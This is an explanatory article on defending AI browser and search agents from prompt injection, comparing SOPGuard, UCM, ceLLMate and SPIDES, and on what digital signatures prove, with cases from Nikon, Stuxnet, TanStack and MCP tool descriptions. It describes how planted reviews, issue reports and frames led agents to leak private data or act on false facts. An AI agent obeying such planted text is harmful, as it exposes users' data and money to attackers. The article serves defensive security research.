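On a shop's page for earphones, the staff set the price, a customer wrote the review, an advertising company fills a banner from its own server, and one line shows the visitor's saved payment card. The price, the review and the card details all come from the shop's domain under one certificate, but an agent should treat them differently. It can act on the price, but it should read the review as only a stranger's opinion and share the card details with nobody except the visitor and the shop.

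### Agents and the same-origin policy

A browser's same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading or changing content from another. The advertiser's script therefore can't read the card details on the page around its banner. The policy doesn't stop users from copying text from one site and pasting it into another. An agent acts with the user's permissions, so it can also move data between sites.

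In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browser agents, one of them in two modes, in January and February 2026. They built test sites with harmless facts about a fictional person named Alice and asked each agent what it could see and do.

| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page if the user asks |
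|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

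The four agents that read frames from other sites would also type into a page. An attacker can therefore steal data by planting an instruction that makes the agent read one site's content and enter it into a form on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode, both with an outer page taking data from a frame inside it and with a frame taking data from the page around it. The attack from inside a frame is more worrying, because banks usually stop other sites from showing their pages in frames, while shops and newspapers routinely show advertisements in frames.

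The researchers found no working injection for the other three agents. In a simple test, the user told each agent to do what the page said, and Atlas obeyed while the other three refused. OpenAI nevertheless declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy is now only as strong as an agent's resistance to prompt injection. The security company Trail of Bits had reached a similar view that January in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which treats each website as a separate trust zone that browsers should isolate from the others.

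The results describe products as they were in early 2026, and the tests usually couldn't show whether the software or the model's training had stopped an agent. The Chrome result fits Google's account that the first version of its design didn't track the sites the agent could read.

Agents can also mix up sites without any planted instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier conversations about other pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might visit a phishing site that lists a false telephone number for the user's bank, lose track of where the number came from, and later give it to the user. A domain check at the time of the visit can't prevent this if the software doesn't store the source with the number.

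On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious with such browsers, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own scripts inside pages. Roesner told the University of Washington's news service that the situation was "a big step back for browser security".

### SOPGuard, UCM and ceLLMate

An obvious fix is to apply the same-origin policy to the agent itself. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SOPGuard, which records the origin of everything the agent reads and attaches it to whatever the agent writes as a result. If the agent is about to enter data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard prompts the user for approval first. It stopped every violation in the researchers' own tests and added 2% to 6% to the running time. Some of those violations involved no attacker. For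 example, a user asks the agent to write a page summary in a text box, and the agent includes private content from a frame with a different origin.

SOPGuard protects the boundary between sites, so it can't distinguish between authors on the same site. The earphones' price and the review have the same origin, so SOPGuard would let an instruction in the review lead to a purchase at the same shop. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case on a simulated social network. A direct message made the agent copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

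SOPGuard also interrupts harmless work. In another task, the agent had to take a product's name from a discount site and look up its normal price elsewhere. Although nothing in the task was secret, it asked for approval 33 times in 25 runs.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, UCM, that separates text by author instead. The site's operator marks everything the operator can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and outside listings, and the agent sees a placeholder in place of each marked part. The agent can query a second model about a review. That model can read the review but can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on a planted command.

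A false value can still make the agent do the wrong thing. Suppose the agent has to find a project called "dotfiles" and invite a colleague to it. It can't see the project names, so it queries the second model about each one. If an attacker writes a project name that tricks that model into returning "yes", the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest extra checks on sensitive actions. UCM also doesn't prevent leaks of private data.

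The third system, ceLLMate, checks requests without looking at the text that prompted them. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators publish a list matching each kind of web request to its meaning, such as "add a comment" or "place an order". For each task, a model chooses the rules that apply, such as a price limit on orders, and the browser blocks any request that breaks them.

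Checking requests is more reliable than checking clicks. When the researchers barred an agent from opening a site directly, it reached the site through a search engine. But ceLLMate doesn't track whether a stranger's text led to a permitted request. If the user allows purchases under £100, a review could still persuade the agent to buy the wrong earphones for £79. The models also have to pick the right rules, which they did in over 94% of cases.

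### How SPIDES works

SPIDES tracks both who vouches for a piece of text and who may receive it. Researchers at Microsoft and two European institutes published it in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. The user lists the origins whose operators they trust. The software treats everything from other origins as untrusted and public.
2. The operators of listed sites label the elements of their pages. One label states whether the operator vouches for the content, and the other names the sites that may receive it.
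3. The software replaces untrusted and private elements with placeholders before the agent sees the page.
4. The agent can send a hidden element to a separate model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder. The agent can also reveal an element, but then it has to work under stricter rules.
5. The software checks the labels before each action and asks the user to approve any action that breaks a rule.

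The example in Zverev and colleagues' paper is a shop page for earphones called Aurora Buds:

| Part of the page | Does the shop vouch for it? | Who may receive it? | What the agent first sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price, £79.00 | Yes | Anyone | The text |
| Customer's review | No | Anyone | A placeholder |
| Saved card ending in 4471 | Yes | The user and the shop | A placeholder |

An advertisement in a frame from an unlisted origin would also be a placeholder, whatever labels the advertiser gave it.

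The software keeps a running label for everything the agent has seen. At the start, the label is "trusted" and anyone may receive the data. If the agent reveals an untrusted element, the label changes to "untrusted" and stays that way. If the agent reveals a private element, the permitted recipients shrink to those that both the old label and the new element allow. After the agent reveals the card, only the user and the shop remain. If it then reveals a bank balance that only the user and the bank may see, the recipients become

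{user, shop} ∩ {user, bank} = {user},

so neither site is still a permitted recipient. The label can only get stricter, so a long task that mixes private data from several sites will tend to need more approvals.

Suppose the user tells the agent to buy the earphones if they cost less than £80. The agent reads the price and places the order without revealing the review, so the software doesn't interrupt. Now suppose the user tells it to buy them only if the reviews are good. The agent then needs to know what strangers wrote. The separate model can summarise the reviews, but the summary is hidden too, and once the agent reveals it, the order needs the user's approval.

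The rules for actions depend on the site:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Always allowed |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a listed site | Allowed if no untrusted text could have influenced it |
| The same actions on an unlisted site, or filling in a form anywhere without submitting it | Allowed if no untrusted text could have influenced it, or if the site may receive all the data involved |
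| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

SPIDES applies the stricter rule to listed sites because it assumes the user has accounts only there. A click on a shopping site where the user is logged in can spend money, while a click on an unknown site can at most send data.

Under these rules, an agent that has read no untrusted text may send private data to a site that isn't a permitted recipient. SPIDES allows this because no attacker can have caused it and many tasks require it. But an agent can also make mistakes by itself, such as pasting card details into the wrong site. SOPGuard would ask the user before the agent did that, and SPIDES might not.

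### The test on 28 sites

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet because no existing test combined harmless tasks across several sites with attacks both within and between them. It is a closed network of 28 websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with 470 pages in total. The simulated user trusts 16 of the sites, and the researchers labelled every element on them.

The agents had to complete 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. The researchers prepared 56 attacks, half meant to cause unauthorised actions and half to obtain private data. In 29 attacks, the attacker's text was a post on a trusted site. Another 16 used third-party frames, and 11 used websites run by attackers. An allowlist of sites the agents could read would have blocked the attackers' websites but let through the 29 posts.

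The researchers assumed a worst-case attacker. When a planted instruction reached the agent's model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's choice. The test therefore measured the defences around the model, not the model's own resistance. They ran every test five times on each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5). They didn't test ceLLMate.

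| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Each range runs from the lowest of the five models to the highest.

SOPGuard's result looks worse than it is, because most of the attacks were outside its purpose. Only 17 of the 56 tried to move private data from one site to another. A defence that stopped exactly those 17 would still let through

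39 ÷ 56 ≈ 70%.

UCM's low attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks tested. UCM stopped all 50 attacks that planted instructions, but the six that planted false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. If half of the attacks had planted false data, UCM's overall rate would have been about 22% to 32%.

Zverev and colleagues also tested an extended version, UCM+, which hides the second model's answers from the agent. UCM+ blocked every attack too, and never asked for approval. SPIDES completed more tasks than UCM+ on all five models. On this evidence, that is the main advantage of SPIDES, and it comes from letting the agent reveal a hidden value when it needs one.

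For three models, the agents completed the most tasks with no defence or with SOPGuard, neither of which hides anything from the model. For the two Claude Opus models, they completed the most with SPIDES, partly because the provider's safety filters blocked some undefended runs when the model's input contained passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid some of that material. A task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

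The 0% follows from the design, provided that every label is right and the user never approves an attack. MicroNet met both conditions because the researchers wrote the labels themselves and their simulated user always told good requests from bad ones. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real operators would mislabel a page or real users would approve an attack.

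Real users probably would. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, against 0.22 for SOPGuard. A user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 requests, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. But SPIDES requires approval only after the agent has read untrusted text, so a request at least means that the action is worth checking.

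### Who writes the labels

With a domain allowlist, the developer relies on the operator for everything on the site, whereas with SPIDES the user relies on the operator only to identify which parts are its own. This delegates much less trust, and an operator is well placed to make the distinction because it knows which parts of its pages hold reviews and which hold account details.

The operator has to be honest, though. A shop could mark flattering reviews as its own text, or vouch for advertisements that it shows from its own server. Nikolić and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that half of internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons not to corrupt their own pages. That is a fair argument against deliberate sabotage but a weaker one against neglect, since Snapchat was also an established company and left its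 open redirect in place for about a year.

The labels also have to be complete, because SPIDES treats any unlabelled element on a listed site as trusted and public. If the shop adds a box for customers' questions and forgets to label it, the agent will read strangers' questions as the shop's own words. If the shop forgets to label an address book, the software will let the addresses be sent to any site.

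If an operator forgets a label in SPIDES, neither the operator nor the user sees any change, whereas forgetting one of the nonces that protect websites from planted scripts breaks the page, so somebody notices. Treating unlabelled elements as untrusted would be safer, but then the agent would see a site with no labels as a page of placeholders, and operators would have to label nearly everything before agents could use their sites.

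Because of this default, the meaning of the user's list matters. Zverev and colleagues define it as a list of operators trusted to label their content, but suggest that users could start from public databases of reputable sites. If a user lists a reputable shop that hasn't added any labels, the software will treat every review there as trusted. The list would be safer if the software first checked that a site uses the labels.

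Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules were enough to mark the untrusted parts of each real site they labelled by hand, which were GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Suppose a site needs 30 rules, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking when the operator redesigns the site. The chance that at least one breaks is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

The 1% is invented, but it shows why somebody has to test the labels after every redesign.

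They also measured the effect of a single missing label. They planted instructions in problem descriptions on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems. When the descriptions were correctly labelled, UCM stopped every attack. When they were left unlabelled, 6% of attacks succeeded against UCM, compared with 8% against a defence that only warned the model and 17% with no defence. The margins of error, between 5 and 8 percentage points, are too wide to rank these three. Without the label, UCM's guarantee no longer held, and the user's safety depended on the model.

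A model could write the labels for operators who don't. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of each page without the text, so that planted instructions couldn't influence it. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit. From their figures, it missed about 7% of the groups on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. An attacker may need only one missed group, so automatic labels can reduce the risk but can't guarantee complete protection.

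Site operators have little reason to add labels until agents use them, and agent makers have little reason to use labels until many sites have them. Meng and colleagues expect operators to cooperate because they already publish similar rules, such as Content Security Policies. But in 2016 few sites had such a policy, and most of the policies were ineffective. Adoption may have improved in the ten years since, but agent labels would start with no adoption.

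Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of earlier label-based systems in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They found that none specified well enough who assigns the first label, and they expect real deployments to fail at that step. They work for a company that develops agent security tools, so they have an interest in the question, but SPIDES's default supports their case.

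The SPIDES paper also notes that users can paste in untrusted text themselves. SPIDES labels the user's request as trusted, so it would do little to protect someone like the Anthropic employee who passed on a colleague's malicious prompt.

Labels identify sites but not the accounts on them, which leaves a gap like the one in Claude Cowork. If a private note may go to docs.example, the label doesn't specify whose document there may receive it. SPIDES normally blocks the misuse at the next step, because saving or publishing requires a click. In the social network case, it let the agent type the recovery address into the public profile but blocked the click that would have saved it. SPIDES assumes that typing alone has no serious effect. But many online editors save every keystroke, so on those sites other readers could see the text before the agent clicks anything.

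The labels are also part of the page, so anyone who takes over the shop's domain can label the whole page as trusted. SPIDES therefore still depends on the name lookup and the certificate.

### Domain filters in search tools

Many agents read the web through a search tool, without displaying pages in a browser. The main control these tools offer developers is a domain filter. OpenAI's *web search* lets a developer name up to 100 allowed domains and applies no filter by default. Anthropic's *Server tools* lets a developer give Claude either a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones.

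These filters compare addresses. On Anthropic's tools, an entry for consulate.example also allows every subdomain, which would include a visitors' forum at forum.consulate.example. The developer can exclude the forum by listing only www.consulate.example, if the official pages are there. SOPGuard distinguishes between subdomains by default, because browsers treat each one as a separate origin.

Anthropic's search tool also accepts a path, so a developer can limit results to consulate.example/visas. The fetching tool, which opens a page at a given address, checks only the domain. An entry with a path never matches there, so if a developer copies the list from the search tool, the agent can't open the page. This is inconvenient but safe, though the developer will probably work around it by allowing the whole domain, which gives the agent access to the forum again.

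Search and fetch may not be subject to the same filter. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that when a company runs Claude Desktop through another provider, that provider carries out the searches, while the company's own network allowlist controls fetching. If an administrator removes a site from the allowlist, Claude can no longer fetch its pages, but search results could still include text from the site.

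A filter can also simply fail to block a listed domain. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or about 6%. This is one person's report about block lists, and the cause is unknown. Developers who depend on a filter can check it by comparing the sources the tool returns with their list.

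Even a filter that works perfectly can't identify who wrote the text on a page. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result gives Claude the page's address, title, age and content. The citation shown to the user contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the text. If a visitor to the consulate's site falsely commented that the visa fee had doubled, the citation would show the consulate's address beside the visitor's sentence. Newer versions of the tool let Claude discard irrelevant results before reading them closely, but the false comment would still be relevant to a question about the fee.

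### Planted text in reputable sources

Researchers have repeatedly got agents to obey text on well-known sites. Meng and colleagues describe an attack in which the user asked OpenAI's Operator to look into a problem report on GitHub, where anyone can post one. Instructions in the report led the agent to fetch the user's private email address from another site and send it to the attacker. Zverev and colleagues cite a similar attack on Perplexity's Comet through Reddit comments. A programming assistant's allowlist would naturally include both GitHub and Reddit.

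Models have become better at ignoring such commands. Nikolić and colleagues tried an established set of attacks planted on GitLab, and none worked on recent models. The researchers had to write stronger versions to get the 17% success rate mentioned above.

False information is harder to resist because it doesn't look like a command. The best evidence is MicroNet's six false-data attacks, all of which used text that users had posted on trusted sites. In these attacks, the researchers let the models respond for themselves. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 40% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 80% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the other three models in between. Six scenarios are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that even strong models often act on a stranger's false statement when it appears on a site the user trusts.

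These attacks counted as successes only if the agent did something harmful, which leaves out cases where it misinforms the user. For example, an agent that looks up visa fees may repeat a false figure to the traveller. SPIDES doesn't prevent that, because the separate model can read hidden text and its answer can go straight to the user. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on actions generally don't prevent misleading summaries, and that this matters more as people act on what agents write.

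Labels could still help if the answer included them. Most travellers would be wary of a fee marked "from a visitor's comment". But a search tool would have to keep the label attached to the text all the way from page to answer, which is difficult. Playwright, the program SPIDES uses to read pages, often merges several elements into one line, so the shop's words and a customer's could end up under a single label. The researchers had to modify Playwright to track which element each character came from. A search company would have to track sources in the same way whenever it split a page into passages for its index.

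Until search tools do this, a developer can choose entries by checking who can publish on a site as well as who runs it. An official gazette or a manufacturer's manual usually has one publisher, while a shop, a code host or an encyclopedia that anyone can edit has thousands. For an important fact, such as a fee or a bank's telephone number, the agent can also check a second site with a different operator, though this helps only if the second site didn't copy the fact from the first.

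## Signed photographs and signed software: what a signature proves

Unlike the labels in SPIDES, which depend on control of the domain, a digital signature relies on a private key that the publisher can keep off the web server. An attacker who hijacks consulate.example can replace the fee table but can't sign the replacement with the consulate's key.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. Any further conclusion about a signed fee table needs an assumption that the signature can't support:

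| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The consulate signed the table | The key is the consulate's, and nobody else can use it |
| The consulate meant to publish it | Somebody checked the table before signing it |
| The fee is correct | The staff were honest and made no mistake |
| The fee is current | The consulate has not changed it since |

An attacker can create a key and sign text with it, so a valid signature helps only if the agent's developer already has a reason to rely on that key.

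Unlike a domain, a signature stays with the content. If the agent finds the fee table in a search engine's stored copy, on a travel site that republished it or at the end of a chain of redirects, it has no connection to the consulate to check, but its software could still verify a signature on the table. The software could also detect a forged table during a registry hijack, provided the developer had obtained the consulate's public key beforehand.

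The fetching tool has to verify the signature before reducing the page to text, because the signature won't match the reduced text. A search tool that returns one passage can't use a signature on the whole page.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the information is current. If the consulate raises its fee, its website will show the new amount, but any saved copy of last year's signed fee table will still pass the signature check. To prevent this, the consulate would have to include an expiry date in the signed text, and the agent's software would have to enforce it.

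### Nikon's photo certificates

Some cameras now sign photographs as they take them, using the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and later edits. On 27 August 2025, Nikon added a Content Credentials service to its Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

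About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a fault that let the camera sign a picture containing an image taken on a camera without the service. He later got his own camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

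heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how Horshack misused an ordinary camera function to get around the authenticity check. Horshack had not stolen a key. The signature on the pug image correctly showed that the camera's key had signed the file. The mistake was to assume that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had captured.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had used the service honestly also lost their proof, much as DigiNotar's honest customers had lost their certificates.

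The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures if its owner didn't reconnect it to Nikon's cloud service. Checking tools also kept accepting Horshack's pictures, because by default they didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, though they rejected the pictures when that check was switched on. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to turn it on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. An agent using such a tool with its default settings would have accepted the flying pug as a photograph.

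Nikon had faced this kind of problem with an earlier system. In an undated notice reposted in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory*, it acknowledged reports that the system could pass altered pictures as originals. Even without such a fault, a camera would sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Stuxnet and other signed malware

Windows shows users the name of a program's verified publisher, and many antivirus programs skip signed files to save time. Both practices make signatures valuable to attackers. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and probably built by a state, included Windows drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies.

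The 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, *Certified Malware*, was the first to measure this kind of abuse systematically. From antivirus records, the researchers collected 153,853 signed files and counted as malware only the 325 that at least 20 antivirus programs had flagged. Of these, 189 had signatures that matched the file, made with 111 certificates. The researchers then worked out how attackers had probably gained use of each key:

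| Source of the key | Certificates |
|---|---|
| A legitimate publisher's key or signing computer | 72 |
| A certificate obtained in a real company's name | 22 |
| A certificate obtained through a shell company | 5 |
| Unclear | 12 |

Eight publishers confirmed the abuse, and five had not known about it. Some had no reason to suspect it, because malware on a developer's computer can infect programs before the developer signs them. Kim and colleagues traced one family of this malware from 180 developers' machines to 93,016 other machines.

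Revocation is harder for programs than for websites. A website can replace its certificate when the old one expires, but people run programs for years, so publishers have an independent authority sign a record of when they signed the program. This keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires, including when the program is malware. Only 27 of the 111 certificates had been revoked, and 109 of the 189 malicious files still had valid signatures in 2017.

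The certificate authority also has to choose the date from which a revocation applies. For Stuxnet, it chose the date the attackers signed the malware, which also invalidated legitimate programs signed later. For seven other certificates, the authority chose a date after the malware's timestamp, so its signature remained valid. *The Broken Shield*, a follow-up by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that some software also kept trusting revoked certificates because it had not received the revocation information.

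Some programs don't verify signatures properly. Kim and colleagues found 34 antivirus products that missed some known ransomware once it carried a signature that didn't match the file. An AI model could make a similar mistake if it read "signed by the consulate" on a page and took this as proof. Ordinary software has to verify the signature and give the model the result.

The problem persists. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million signed files that were malicious or unwanted, many of them adware. Publicly trusted authorities had issued 23,252 of the certificates used to sign these files. The researchers could determine how attackers had obtained only 602 of those certificates, and 284 of these cases involved stolen keys. Authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware.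 None of the figures from either study shows how likely a signed program is to be malicious, because both studies started with files that antivirus software had already flagged.

### TanStack: an accurate record of a compromised build

A publisher can keep its keys safe and still sign malware if an attacker controls the signing process. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries distributed through npm.

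Npm can show where a package came from through a signed record called provenance:

1. An automated system builds the package from the publisher's source code.
2. The system obtains a short-lived identity for that build, and a signing service issues a certificate for it.
3. The system signs a record of the source repository, the build instructions and the machine type.
4. Npm publishes the record with the package, and anyone can verify it.

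This protects against an impostor who uploads a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't produce a record that leads to the real repository.

On 11 May attackers got their own code into TanStack's build process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The build process already had permission to publish, so they did not have to steal TanStack's npm access keys, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware collected passwords and keys from the computers of people who installed the packages, and used those credentials to spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers.

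The malicious packages had valid and entirely accurate provenance. They came from TanStack's repository and its usual build process. Users had assumed that this process ran only what TanStack intended. A rule that accepted packages only from TanStack's own build system would have let them through.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) corrects several reports that the packages met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for secure software builds. Npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that builds can't affect one another or reach the signing credentials, so users rely on the build platform to protect the build instead of on each developer. SLSA says a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack, but that an attacker who fully controls the code in a trusted build can still get a valid record.

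Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack received no alert of its own, and later said the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't broken some tests. Both builds that published the malicious packages had failed, so SLSA suggests alerting whenever a failed build publishes something. TanStack removed the unsafe build settings, pinned the outside components it used to specific versions and tightened its controls on publishing.

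SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, an unexpected difference between the two packages reveals tampering. A rebuild would have exposed the TanStack malware, which was added during the build. It wouldn't expose malicious code in the source, because both packages would contain it.

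Similar attacks followed. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to release malicious versions of at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance, according to the security research team Unit 42. In November attackers used stolen credentials to release malicious versions of two tools from Ethersphere, a decentralised storage project. One malicious version was the latest on npm for about 75 minutes, and Ethersphere withdrew the other after about eight and a half hours (Khandelwal, 2026, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware*).

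### OpenAI's month with two certificates

The TanStack malware also reached the computers of two OpenAI employees who had access to source code repositories containing the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from these repositories, but that the company found no misuse of it and no malware signed in its name.

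OpenAI replaced its signing certificates as a precaution. It announced this on 13 May but delayed revoking the old Mac certificate until 12 June, because revocation could stop people from installing or opening apps signed with it. Microsoft had given the Dutch government a week's delay for a similar reason in 2011.

OpenAI had better protection while it delayed revoking its certificate. By default, a Mac opens a new app only if Apple has also approved it, a step called notarization. OpenAI had Apple refuse new approvals under the old certificate. A thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT app, but Macs would block it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

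As with the name lookup and the certificate check, a second signer helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weakness. TanStack's packages and their provenance came from the same build process, so one attack compromised both, whereas Apple's approval came from a separate company.

OpenAI had also begun making its computers wait before installing newly released packages, but the two employees' machines didn't yet have that setting. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious TanStack packages and both Ethersphere releases, provided researchers still found them as quickly. An agent that installs software can easily follow the same rule. But urgent fixes would also arrive a day late, including updates like those that blocked eMudhra's compromised keys.

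### Signed descriptions of tools

Agents often find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside programs. An MCP server sends the agent a list describing each tool and the inputs it needs. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to choose a tool.

An attacker can copy the name and description of a well-known tool, or hide instructions in a description. A provider can also change a tool after the user has approved it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, point out that standard MCP descriptions include nothing with which to verify who wrote them or whether they have changed. Their proposal adds signatures:

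1. The tool's provider writes a description that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs it.
2. The agent's software verifies the signature with the provider's public key and hides or flags the tool if the check fails.
3. The user approves the tool and its permissions.
4. The software stores a fingerprint of the approved description.
5. If the description changes, the software asks the user again.

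The signed description can include a fingerprint of the tool's interface, so a change to the interface also requires a new version. But an MCP server often runs on the provider's computers, where the provider can make it copy users' documents without changing the interface, the description or the signature. Frequent updates would also lead to frequent approval requests, which users tend to accept without much thought.

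Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code. A December 2025 survey of MCP security, *Systematization of Knowledge*, describes the method as a proposed defence and recommends verifying signatures when the agent loads a tool and again when it uses one. It also describes a central registry that would store providers' public keys, signed descriptions and a history of changes. Users would rely on the registry to match each key to the right provider.

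A signed description can still be misleading. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two competing tools that look up programming documentation. In one tool's description, the provider praised it highly and urged models to use it for any question about code. A model could choose that tool even when the user had asked for the other. A signature on the description would confirm only that it came from the provider.

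Ye and colleagues instead generate a new description from the tool's code, then test its claims by running the tool. On 52 tools, agents completed 4.3% more tasks on average with the new descriptions than with the originals, and each description cost about one cent to produce. When attackers put misleading names in the code, they succeeded 44.7% to 67.4% of the time. The researchers call the method resilient because the success rate didn't rise over 15 rounds of attacks, but that rate is still high. The method also needs access to the code, which a provider that runs its tool remotely may not share.

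Chrome also warns in its guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents, that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents are built to trust, according to *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026).

Signing an agent's identity has a similar limit. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents for supercomputers, describes an agent that has valid credentials but follows planted text and sends out data. Other systems can verify which agent made a request, but not whose instructions it was following.

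### Signed parts of a prompt

Developers can also sign the text they give to a model. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) proposes the following method:

1. The application divides a prompt into parts and labels each one, for example as trusted instructions or untrusted content.
2. It signs each part together with its label.
3. A separate program verifies the signatures and rejects the prompt if any of them is invalid.
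4. The model receives the labelled parts and should take instructions only from the trusted ones.

The signatures stop an attacker from forging a "trusted" label in a comment, because the attacker can't sign it. But they can't make the model obey the labels in step 4. No existing model had been trained to do this, so Peh explained the labels in the prompt.

In tests on models from two providers, attacks succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without the labels and in none of 300 with them. Even if the cases were independent, zero successes in 300 cases would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The attacks used commands hidden in user-submitted text and forged labels. Peh did not test instructions in documents retrieved from elsewhere, which are the main danger for an agent that browses the web. Peh also assumed that nobody had stolen the signing key.

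It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the signatures. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated trusted from untrusted text without signatures, using markers tuned by training. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time on one benchmark and at most 0.19% on another. But in the test by Lan and colleagues, plain labels on web text made no difference to a small model. The choice of model and markers may therefore matter more than the signatures, which are useful mainly against forged labels.

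These methods are at very different stages:

| What somebody signs | In use? | Evidence against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and packages | Yes, widely | None: designed to detect forged or altered software |
| Photographs | Yes, on some cameras | None: designed to show a picture's origin |
| Tool descriptions | Demonstration code | An argument based on the design |
| Parts of a prompt | Prototype | 300 test cases, without retrieved documents |

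In Prompt Fencing, the application signs everything, including a stranger's comment that it has labelled untrusted. Its signature identifies the application, not the comment's author, so it can't replace the consulate's signature on its fee table.

### Which signers to accept

A developer could give an agent a list of trusted signers instead of trusted domains. The agent could then accept the consulate's signed fee table from any website that had copied it, and ignore an unsigned comment on the consulate's own page. A change in the domain's ownership would not matter as long as the consulate kept its key.

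Most web text has no signature, so an agent that accepted only signed text could not answer most questions. Signatures also have the same adoption problem as labels. They are therefore more realistic for software, tool descriptions and a few kinds of official information than for general browsing. In those categories, a developer can refuse anything unsigned. Elsewhere, the agent can treat a signature as additional evidence without assuming that unsigned text is false.

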